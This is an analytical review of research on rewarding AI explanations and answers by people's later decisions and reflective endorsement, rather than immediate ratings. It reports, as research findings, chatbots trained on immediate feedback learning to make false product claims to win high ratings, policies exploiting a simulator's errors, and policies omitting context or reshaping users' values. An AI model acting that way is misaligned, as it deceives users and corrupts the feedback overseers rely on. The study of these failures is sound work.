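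They also reanalysed two published experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that most influenced an AI model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. A small pilot without explanations could have shown this in advance.

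In the hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, almost as much as highlighting the important ones. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. If an experiment compares an explanation only with no explanation, researchers may attribute to its content an effect that meaningless marks would also have had.

### Training on readers' decisions

Shu and colleagues' method, HD-RL, uses this approach to train a model. The reward for an explanation is the estimated chance that a person who reads it will decide correctly. Their main task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short online post.

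Researchers had GPT-5.4 write an AI version of each of 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote explanations for 60% of the posts, as short lists of features to look for, such as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts". The explanations didn't reveal whether the model thought a person or an AI had written the post. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers read the posts with these explanations and made 21,263 decisions about who had written them, of which 51.3% were right.

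The researchers then built a simulator of these readers by training small neural networks to predict, from a post and an explanation, how likely people were to say that an AI had written the post. Given two explanations of the same new post, the simulator ranked the more helpful one higher 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half right.

To train the policy, the researchers had it write eight explanations for each of a new set of posts. Since they knew who had written each post, they could read off the simulator's estimate, $q$, of the chance that a reader would get it right. The reward was

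$$r = \log q$$

with small penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.69 to the reward, whereas raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only 0.29. The policy therefore gains most by fixing explanations that would mislead nearly everyone.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the same model on preferences. They had 1,819 people make 18,891 choices between explanations, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to those choices, and used its scores as the reward. They then randomly assigned 1,277 new participants to seven conditions and collected 14,789 decisions about posts not used in training. The table gives estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between people and posts.

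| What participants saw | All posts, % | Human-written, % | AI-written, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Explanations from the untrained model | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| The same, after showing the model helpful and misleading examples | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
| Explanations trained on preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Explanations from a model trained to identify the author itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
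| HD-RL, with an LLM in place of human readers | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| HD-RL | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

As intended, people in a separate test preferred the preference-trained model's explanations to those of the leading models 62.2% of the time. But readers of these explanations were right only 54.0% of the time, 3.8 points more than people who saw no explanation and 9.8 points less than readers of HD-RL's. The 3.8-point difference could be due to chance, but the 9.8-point difference is very unlikely to be. The experiment was imperfect because volunteers could stop whenever they liked and the seven conditions didn't all run at the same time. A second experiment, on guessing the party of US politicians from their speeches, found a similar gain for HD-RL (61.7%, against 50.7% with the speech alone) but didn't include a preference-trained model for comparison.

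### Why preferences missed what mattered

Some explanations of AI-written posts pointed to signs of AI authorship, and others to signs of a human author, such as slang or strong feelings. In the original data, people who read the first kind of explanation were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the second kind. Yet when people chose between one of each, they preferred the first kind only 50.8% of the time. Their preferences barely reflected this difference, even though it did most to determine whether an explanation helped. They did favour longer explanations, choosing the longer one 58.7% of the time when it was over 50 words longer.

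This is understandable, because someone who can't tell who wrote a post can't judge which explanation supports the correct answer. Collecting another 18,891 choices of the same kind would not have helped. HD-RL's reward includes the correct answer, which the raters didn't have.

Correct answers alone were not enough. The model trained to identify authors reached 85.6% accuracy, but readers given its explanations were right only 54.7% of the time. Replacing human readers with a language model worked little better. The language model was a poor substitute because it was already right 76.4% of the time with the original explanations, far more often than people, and so did not need the help they did. The large gain came only from combining correct answers with real people's decisions.

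HD-RL's reward is a proxy for how often readers decide correctly, and training exploited its errors. The simulator predicted that readers of HD-RL's explanations would be right 71.2% of the time, 7.5 points above the actual figure before adjustment, whereas it slightly underestimated accuracy for readers of the preference-trained explanations. Training harder against the same simulator might increase this overestimate without helping readers, so a developer would need to keep collecting new decisions from readers.

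Readers also had much more to gain. If a model can identify authors with 85.6% accuracy, an ideal reader could do at least as well, over 35 points better than guessing. Unaided participants barely beat guessing, calling about 55% of posts human whether or not a human had written them. HD-RL's readers gained less than 14 points.

Showing people the model's verdict would probably have raised accuracy further, at least among those who followed it. Shu and colleagues left it out so that readers would not anchor on it and would keep control of the decision. That aim is sensible, but the reward doesn't measure whether an explanation achieves it. The experiment also didn't test how well people could judge posts once the explanations were gone. Across all the conditions, accuracy did not detectably improve as people judged more posts. HD-RL's explanations led to better decisions, but there is little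 sign that they taught anyone to recognise AI writing.

### Who chooses the goal

HD-RL scores a correct decision as 1 and an incorrect one as 0 for every reader. Suppose half the essays a teacher checks are AI-written, and she considers a false accusation five times as bad as a missed case. If she judged essays as well as HD-RL's readers judged posts, she would accuse 33.3% of the honest students and miss 39.2% of the AI-written essays. Her average loss per essay would be 0.5 × 0.333 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.392 × 1, or about 1.03. Accusing nobody would reduce that loss to 0.5. She could also reduce it by requiring stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but HD-RL does not reward the policy for helping her do that.

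The reward also averages over readers, who may need different explanations. In the exam experiment, participants who might have solved a problem with more time judged the answer correctly 47.4% of the time without an explanation and 64.0% with arguments on both sides. For participants who said they already knew the answer, the figures were 80.0% and 61.5%. There were few such participants, so their drop in accuracy may be noise. If it is real, a reward based on the average would favour two-sided explanations whenever the first group was large enough, even though they made the second group less accurate.

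HD-RL could not have learned which readers needed which explanation, because the researchers collected no demographic information and each pairing of a post with an explanation received only about four decisions. A personalised version would need information about each reader and far more data, and it would have the same shortage of evidence per person as the personalised reward models.

The mathematics doesn't require everyone to have the same goal. A developer could replace the 1 and 0 with numbers for how bad each mistake would be for the teacher. For cases where nobody knows the reader's goal, Guo and colleagues propose testing an explanation against a class of decision problems and looking at the worst result. But HD-RL, like the scorer for web-searching agents, also needs a known correct answer for every training example. Researchers can easily supply one for Reddit posts because they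 know where each post came from. For the vaccine question, someone would first have to find out what the person asking was trying to do.

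## Ratings given now and what people endorse on reflection

People's ratings can also conflict with their own goals. Suppose a student tells an assistant that she wants to learn statistics, then uses it for her weekly problems. When it offers both a full worked solution and a hint, she rates the solution 95 out of 100 and the hint 40. She barely passes the exam, and afterwards she wishes the assistant had given her hints. A reward model trained on her ratings would score full solutions higher, and it would appear to capture her preferences very well because it would predict nearly every choice she made.

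Neither her ratings nor her statements directly show what she would endorse after informed reflection. "I want to learn" is a stated preference, which she may have expressed because students are supposed to, and it doesn't show how many evenings she would give up to learn.

Her wish after the exam is better evidence, but a later rating can mislead too. She may be upset about her mark, or the exam may have happened to cover her weakest topics. Good advice often turns out badly, as Howard's calculations showed, so a low rating after a bad outcome may reflect only bad luck.

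People can also endorse a choice that didn't get the best result. Suppose hints would have served one of the student's goals by raising her mark ten points, but her father was ill that month and she needed the evenings. She might still stand by her choice of full solutions, even knowing the effect on her mark.

### Second thoughts and better information

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. The student may similarly want the full solution but wish she were not moved by that desire. On this account, her rating can be sincere and still not show what she endorses.

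Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so we need some further reason to give it authority. The student's wish to be diligent might come from years of nagging by her parents, and she might be glad to lose it.

Peter Railton's 1986 account relies on information instead. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed self acts as an adviser, which matters for the student because a version of her who had mastered statistics would need neither a hint nor a solution, but could still say which would be better for someone who hadn't.

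The two accounts can conflict. The student might want to be someone who works from hints, but only because she falsely believes that hints always teach more. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) report that their earlier research found that students' preferences about education rested on inaccurate folk theories, and that the preferences changed when someone corrected those beliefs.

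In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences should be the target at all. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is at best evidence of those values and reasons. They also argue that raters mostly make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, such as how well a response follows its instructions, which differ from judgements of what is good for the user as a whole. The student's 95 may mean only that the solution was complete and clear. If so, she never contradicted herself, and it is a mistake to treat her rating as a judgement of what she should have received.

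Better information can close only some of the gaps between a person's earlier and later preferences. If the student changes her mind because she learns how memory works, there is good reason to consider her later preference the better one. If she gives up statistics for music, neither preference is more informed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that training continues to use the preferences people had when developers collected the data, even as those people change.

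Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what someone wants, respects the values behind a request, and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. This ideal is easier to apply than asking what someone would want under ideal conditions, because raters can judge whether a good tutor would give this answer to a student who says she wants to learn. But their judgements would still reflect a shared standard of tutoring, so the assistant would have to learn separately what this student wants from a tutor.

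### Two kinds of want behind the same behaviour

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show why watching people for longer can fail to reveal what they endorse, even when a company cares only about its users' welfare. In their model of an online feed, a person has an impulsive self that reacts to each item and a considered self that thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay on the feed.

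The same model can describe the student working through one solution after another. Let $\bar v$ be the average value to her considered self of each solution while she is still benefiting, and $W$ the value of the time it takes. After each solution, she will benefit from another with probability $q$, and impulse will make her take another regardless with probability $p$. Her expected net value $S$ and the expected number of solutions $T$ are

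$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the solutions she wanted, and the second covers those she took on impulse after she had stopped benefiting. If $E[S]$ would be negative, her considered self never opens the assistant. With $\bar v = 4$ and $W = 1$, two very different students look the same:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Solutions taken | Solutions wanted | Net value |
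|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly considered use | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Mostly impulsive use | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes neither the average session length nor the probability of any particular length, so a developer could not tell these students apart even with a million records of session length.

Trying to lengthen the sessions could then do harm. If a developer made the assistant more tempting for the impulsive student, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 6/7, she would take eight solutions on average and get no net value from them. Any further increase would make her stop using it, so the developer would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

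Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could separate the two cases. One is to survey students after each session and compare their answers with the session's length. For the considered student, longer sessions are always better, and a session with ten solutions has a net value of about 24 units. For the impulsive student, the value peaks at three or four solutions and is close to zero after ten. Researchers could also ask each student how many solutions she had wanted, and the answers would average five for one student and two for the other.

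Return visits also help, because the decision to come back is considered rather than impulsive. If a change makes sessions longer but visits rarer, it has probably strengthened impulse. A pause between items gives people a chance to reconsider and leave, so those who often quit at a pause were probably continuing out of impulse. Automatic playback reduces that chance. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them mainly to learn when behaviour is a good guide.

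An assistant that waits for a request may be less prone to this problem than a feed. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts the impulse, but previews of the options can trigger it again. A button offering the next solution might have the same effect as a preview.

The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. It can help a developer detect a conflict between the two selves, but it gives no reason to favor either. It would also misdescribe the student if she had thought carefully about her deadline and decided she needed the full solution.

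### Judging events from the later state

Kanwal and Tran try to build endorsement into the definition of a well-behaved system. They describe a course of events, $\tau$, as a sequence that includes the state of the world, the person's beliefs, her preferences $\theta_t$ at each time $t$, and what the AI did. The system tries to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate this, but may only follow courses of events that satisfy

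$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_T$ is her preferences at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events, judged by those preferences, and $\varepsilon$ is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if she can point to a readily available change she would have preferred. The student can point to one, because the assistant could easily have given hints.

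The result depends on the choice of $T$. At midnight, after handing in the problems, she may be delighted with the solutions. After the exam, she regrets them. Five years later, in a job without statistics, she may be glad she spent those evenings with friends. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement is relative to the time of evaluation, and mention judging over a longer window as an alternative. They also leave open how to measure $D_{\text{refl}}$, which a developer would need to do to apply their constraint.

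### Ratings after the consequences

The most direct way to measure later judgements is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to avoid the wait. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to a chatbot and acts on its advice. A language model then simulates the outcome, which the evaluator sees before comparing the chatbot's responses.

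The simulation is used because an immediate rating of advice includes a prediction of how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the buyer expects to be happy with the television and rates the conversation highly. In the simulation, the outcome depends on the television's real features, not on what the chatbot said about them, so even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to lie about them.

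Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using 10,000 comparisons by a simulated evaluator. When the evaluator gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shoppers' decisions fell below zero. Both satisfaction and real value rose when the evaluator gave feedback with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. Everyone rated the chatbot immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. The researchers scored the real value of each decision as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with cheaper products scoring higher. They counted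 buyers as regretting the purchase if they chose to return it.

| Training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first column would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's ratings at the end of the conversation did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions.

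This is good evidence that a rating given before the consequences can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because the researchers assigned the requirement and it never changed. People revised their ratings because they had learned a fact, as Lonnie would have done, and didn't have to reconsider whether 8K resolution was worth wanting. The student's case requires both new facts and a judgment about what is worth wanting. A simulator could perhaps estimate her exam mark after a term of full solutions, but someone would still have to judge whether the higher mark was worth the evenings it would take.

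In hindsight, people also tend to see only the outcome of the option they chose. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would never find out. The student knows how the exam went after a term of being given solutions, but can only imagine how it would have gone after a term of hints.

Some methods use the word "regret" without collecting any later judgement. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats an ordinary rating as an estimate of how far a response falls short of the best available one, as the rater anticipates it when giving the rating. The student's regret after the exam would not be used.

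Most evidence from everyday life comes from social media. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using it. These people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Kanwal and Tran describe one in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election reported greater well-being and became less politically polarised, but also followed the news less. Someone could be happier and still not endorse being less informed, so well-being alone doesn't show what these people valued about the information.

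For a more specific test of assistants, researchers could randomly assign students to get hints or full solutions by default, collect ratings each week, and ask after the exam which default they would choose for their next course. They could then show the students each group's average marks and free time and ask again. The first answer would show whether the weekly ratings predicted later judgements, and any change in the second would show how far those judgements depended on facts the students could not have learned from their own experience. Without such a study, the size of the gap between ratings and endorsement for ordinary questions is largely unknown. Kirk and colleagues can only warn that the flattery people reward in short-term ratings may harm them later.

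### What developers say they want

Developers' public documents now describe a target closer to what people endorse on reflection than to the ratings they give. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. The Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's new guidance on context explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. It also asks models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

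A model that followed this guidance would take into account that the student had said she wanted to learn. But OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the update and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution, which the company released in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should think and behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It accepts that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but says the situation is different if the person has expressed a desire to improve their own abilities.

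These documents state aims, but a scorer could still reward something else. Raters who see only the student's question and two answers can't apply either company's standard to her. They would also need her earlier statement and, preferably, evidence of how she later felt about similar help.

### A later self that the assistant helped to shape

Suppose one assistant gives the student hints all term and keeps telling her that serious people work things out for themselves. Another gives her solutions and tells her that nobody will need statistics in ten years. In either case, she might fully endorse the help she received by the end of the term. Both outcomes would satisfy Kanwal and Tran's condition on endorsement, so the condition can't show which was better. A policy trained on endorsement could also learn to change people's standards when that is easier than helping them. Simulated hindsight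 prevents a chatbot from being rewarded for lying about a product, but not from being rewarded for changing what the evaluator cares about.

Kanwal and Tran respond with further conditions. One limits how far and how fast the system may move a person's preferences away from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. Another forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which her preferences depend. This second condition would rule out the claim that nobody will need statistics, if the evidence is against it. It would still allow the remark about serious people, because that is a value judgement.

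The limit on influence can restrict good teaching, which can change people a great deal. It is based on the distance between two sets of preferences, regardless of the direction of the change, so a student's coming to love statistics would count toward the limit as much as coming to despise it. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path is itself harmful, as with addiction.

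A stricter rule, which they attribute to Carroll and co-authors, would accept a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. The student who wants to learn might prefer silence to a full solution, and the student who wants to go to bed might prefer silence to a hint. The rule would then allow neither response, and the assistant would have to stay silent.

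A more practical check would be to tell the later student how the assistant had influenced her and show her what the other assistant's students came to think. If she still approved, her approval would count for more. It wouldn't prove she was right to change, but the same is true of people's approval of their own schooling and upbringing, which few would dismiss entirely.

### Reflection that doesn't settle

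The student might also keep changing her mind indefinitely. Her views at midnight, after the exam and five years later all differ, and there is no obvious last moment at which to ask her. Frankfurt's account faces a similar problem, because she could have a third desire about her second one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some values may have no common scale, so even perfect reflection would leave her unable to rank an evening with friends against a better grasp of statistics.

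A scorer can still use the judgments her reflections share. At all three times she would reject a solution with a mistake in it, and she would probably reject a hint so vague that it wasted her evening. Where her reflections differ, a single number would hide the difference, and the assistant does better to leave the choice to her. Kanwal and Tran's last condition has this effect, since it says that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep her options open.

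### Overriding a present request

If the student asks for a full solution and the assistant gives her a hint because it thinks her future self would approve, it puts its guess about her ahead of what she said. That guess may be wrong, since the assistant doesn't know about her father's illness unless she mentions it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader reason for caution. OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everybody. It prefers models that follow instructions within set limits, even when some people would disagree with the result.

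This is a strong objection to refusing the solution, but a much weaker one to asking whether she would like a hint first. Both desires are the student's own, and she told the assistant about one of them. Pointing out that they conflict leaves the decision to her. She could also decide in advance by telling the assistant to offer hints on weekdays and full solutions on the night of a deadline. Kleinberg and colleagues regard such voluntary restraints as evidence about what people want, and a developer could learn from how many users choose them.

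The order of the two answers also matters, because she can ask for the solution after reading a hint but can't forget a solution she has read. Suppose an unwanted hint does 1 unit of harm through delay and annoyance, and a solution does 5 if she would have endorsed a hint. Offering the hint first is then better on average whenever the chance that she would endorse it exceeds one in six. The chance might be lower for a student who has said nothing about learning, in which case the assistant should simply answer her question. Even for the student who wants to learn, the calculation no longer applies once she has seen the offer of a hint and asked for the solution anyway.

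## Scoring information with a better-informed rater

Some facts that would change a person's rating, such as an exam mark, don't exist until later, but others already exist and the rater doesn't have them. The beginner would have rated the plain vaccine answer lower if someone had first shown him the missing allergy warning. Some researchers therefore propose informing the rater, or a language model acting for the rater, before asking for a score.

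### A buyer that can forget

Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge information until they have it, a problem economists call the buyer's inspection paradox. He noted that the problem would disappear if sellers could control how buyers used the information. But he doubted that any law could fully secure that control, because using information productively reveals at least part of it. A person who has read something also can't promise to forget it.

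Software can delete the text a language model has read and keep only the model's decision. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. The conference version is *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024). A person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget. Vendor agents offer passages for sale, and the buyer agent reads the most promising ones in full before deciding which to buy. The system erases the passages it rejects, and the agent answers using only those it bought. It can also ask follow-up questions and buy more passages.

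*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for inventors who fear an investor will steal their idea. AI agents examine the idea and settle the payment inside tamper-proof hardware. In the paper's model, spending caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the benefit even if the agents make mistakes.

Rahaman and colleagues stocked their market with passages from 725 papers about language models. Llama 2 wrote questions that individual passages could answer, and the researchers kept 110 of them. They call the passage each question was based on the gold passage. The table shows how purchases changed, in percentage points, when buyers could read the passages instead of only the paper and section titles.

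| Buyer | Gold passage only | Gold passage and others | Only others | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 |

Inspection helped GPT-4 find the gold passage, which it bought about 19 points more often in total. Llama 2 bought it only about 5 points more often, and improved mainly by no longer buying other passages alongside it. GPT-4's gain suggests that buyers can't reliably judge relevance from titles alone, although Leppälä thought they could judge it in advance.

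Inspection also led to better answers for the same money. Without it, quality stopped improving once a buyer had spent about 50 credits (an average passage cost about 10). But GPT-4 judged the answers, partly by comparing them with a reference answer that GPT-4 could supply without buying anything. Such a test gives little credit for facts GPT-4 didn't know, which are the ones most worth buying. In a check of 50 comparisons, two people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

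The buyers had biases too. When two paraphrases of one passage cost the same, GPT-3.5 reliably avoided buying both only if it first simulated a debate between a character who wanted the best answer and one who wanted to limit spending. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes when one paraphrase cost more than the other. Llama 2 seemed to treat a low price as a sign of low quality. It also preferred the last passage, while GPT-3.5 tended not to choose the first.

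These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably avoid most of these mistakes. But the instructions give the buyer the question, the passages, the prices and the budget, and nothing about the person asking, which better models would not fix. In one experiment, the gold passage's price rose from 0 to 80 credits while two alternatives stayed at 10, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 increasingly switched to the alternatives. This looks sensible, but nobody can say at what price they should have switched without knowing how much a good answer is worth to the person paying.

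The instructions for follow-up questions cover whether the client wants a short or elaborate answer, but the agent has to guess this from how general the question is. The immunologist and the beginner asked the same question, so the agent would guess the same for both.

### A claim without its context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that inspection isn't enough, because a true statement can mislead a reader who lacks the context.

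Suppose a reader must state the probability that a company will go bankrupt this year, and her utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. She starts at 0.1. A true claim that the company's largest customer has left raises her estimate to 0.4. Adding the context that a new customer has replaced most of the lost business would lower it to 0.2.

The paper compares only the gains if the event occurs, which are ln 4 for the claim alone and ln 2 for the claim with its context. Averaging the gains over both outcomes, using the reader's new probabilities, gives the value after reading. For the claim alone, this is 0.311, the same as for the forecaster whose estimate of rain rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Someone who also knows the context would average the same gains using probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.047.

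| What the reader sees | Her estimate | Value by her own beliefs | Value to someone who knows the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Claim and context | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Hearing the claim alone leaves her worse off than hearing nothing, yet she would score it seven times as high as the fuller answer. A policy trained on her scores would learn to omit the context without saying anything false.

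A suspicious reader could partly protect herself against a seller who leaves out unfavorable context. In the paper's example, the context is twice as likely to strengthen the claim as to weaken it, and if it strengthens the claim, her estimate rises to 0.5. A seller who wanted high scores would include the context only when it helped. If the reader knew that the seller had it, she could take its absence as a bad sign and lower her estimate to 0.2 herself. The beginner can't do this with the vaccine answer, because he doesn't know that allergies matter.

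### Information about information

More information can help a buyer decide whether to buy a claim, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let the buyer consult the market about a purchase before making it. One vendor offers the claim about the lost customer. Another offers the news of the replacement to anyone considering that claim, and a third can offer evidence about the replacement. The process stops after a fixed number of levels.

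In a simple version, the buyer makes each decision using only the facts it bought for that decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show how this can fail with a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are best, rice is somewhat unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. Vendors first offer two facts about the meal, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help the buyer choose between these facts, another vendor offers a third, that boiling removes the toxins. The buyer knows about boiling while choosing which warnings to buy, but no longer knows it when choosing the meal. The best it can do is buy the warning about toxins and eat rice.

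Their *recursive inspection protocol* keeps every purchased fact available for all later decisions. The language model starts at the deepest level, where it can read every offer. It buys facts from that level, discards the rest, and moves to the purchase that those facts were meant to inform. It continues until it makes the original decision, using only facts it has bought. At each step, it takes into account how a purchase will affect all remaining decisions. It therefore buys the fact about boiling to help choose the meal, and still has that fact when it makes the choice.

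They prove that, averaged over the offers a buyer might receive, the recursive protocol does at least as well as any other protocol that makes buyers pay for each fact they use in the decision for which a vendor offered it. The proof starts with any rival protocol and replaces its choices with the recursive protocol's, working backward from the final decision. No replacement lowers the expected result.

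The theorem doesn't imply that the buyer makes the best purchases in every case. Suppose boiled legumes are worth 10 and the buyer pays 3 for the facts that lead them to boil the legumes, for a net gain of 7. In hindsight, boiling the legumes and buying nothing would have gained 10, but without the facts the buyer had no reason to boil them.

The theorem also takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the missing fact. It accounts for prices but not the effort of reading, and it assumes a buyer who draws every correct conclusion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for such a market, intended for uses such as fact-checking and product reviews, but they report no test of whether it improves people's decisions.

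### Rewarding each statement for what it adds

Vendors in a market can sell information they already have, but a model in training has to generate it. For training, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *marginal-value mechanism*, which extends an earlier proposal for yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions. Copies of one model take turns to add a piece of information, until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. After each statement, the rater notes what she would now do. At the end, she uses everything she has read to judge how much each change of plan was worth. The reward for statement $n$ is

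$$R_n = E[U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all statements}] - p_n$$

where $a_n$ is the action she would have taken after that statement and $p_n$ is its cost.

If one copy makes the claim about the lost customer and the next adds the context, the claim scores −0.047 and the context scores 0.092. The sum is 0.044, the value of having both. A copy that predicts this does better by giving the claim and its context together. It then gets the full 0.044, and the next copy has nothing to add.

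Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the mechanism leads to this pattern in general, if every copy correctly anticipates the others. The first copy makes a statement that no later copy could gain reward by extending, given the replies the extension would provoke, and the other copies stay silent. If several statements meet this condition, the first copy chooses the one the rater would value most just after reading it. The number of turns has to stay open, because a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward.

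This can still hide the truth. Suppose a patient believes her old drug is 1 unit better than a new one, when the new one is actually 1 unit better. A true claim that carries a small penalty would change her mind. A true but misleading objection with an equally small penalty would change it back, and rebutting it carries a penalty of 100. No copy would accept a penalty of 100 to gain 1, so the objection would stand and the claim would score −1. The first copy therefore never makes the claim.

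This is the paper's own example of the mechanism's main weakness, with drugs in place of its abstract options. Its authors hope for a proof that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the truth, but don't have one. Even with such a proof, a limit of 100 would offer little protection to a patient who has only 1 unit to lose.

The result also depends on how much the choice matters to the patient. If the new drug were better by 200 units, the rebuttal would earn 200 − 100 = 100. A copy that expected the rebuttal would not raise the objection, so the claim would stand and the 100 would not be deducted. The mechanism would therefore give the truth to a patient with 200 units at stake but not to one with 1 unit at stake. It can treat both correctly only if it can distinguish between them.

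### Good beliefs and someone else's stakes

Both mechanisms improve the rater's beliefs but take her utilities, $U$, as given. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want the model to supply the information the rater would choose if she had all the model's information. Like Railton's account of the informed adviser, their proposal makes sense only if the informed self still cares about what is good for the real person.

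If users do the rating themselves, they apply their own utilities. But the beginner who wanted a quick answer about a vaccine is unlikely to read a long exchange between copies of a model. A language model would probably read it for him, as in the Bazaar. If the language model rates the answer using generic utilities, its score will be well informed but won't be based on his values.

Suppose Ana and Ben are each planning an outdoor event worth 10 if dry. A wet event is worth −20 to Ana and −5 to Ben, but a stand-in uses −12 for everyone. When a forecast raises the chance of rain from 0.1 to 0.4, the stand-in calculates the value of going ahead as 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. This is still positive, so it scores the forecast as changing nothing, and Ana never sees it. By her own values, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she loses the 2 units she would have saved by cancelling.

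If the forecast put the chance at 0.5, the stand-in would expect −1 from going ahead, so it would buy the forecast for both of them. Ben would go ahead anyway, so the purchase would waste his money. Deeper inspection wouldn't help in either case, because the stand-in already has the right probability.

Language models apply utilities of their own when nobody supplies any. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models written medical cases and asked how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. From the answers, they inferred how heavily each model weighted a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary hospital visit. This ratio varied widely between models, and even within one model, depending on how much it reasoned before answering.

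The models were very good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care, so they differed mainly in how they weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary visits. The preference doesn't explain all of it, because the service also caught fewer emergencies than the probability estimates of its reported underlying model would allow.

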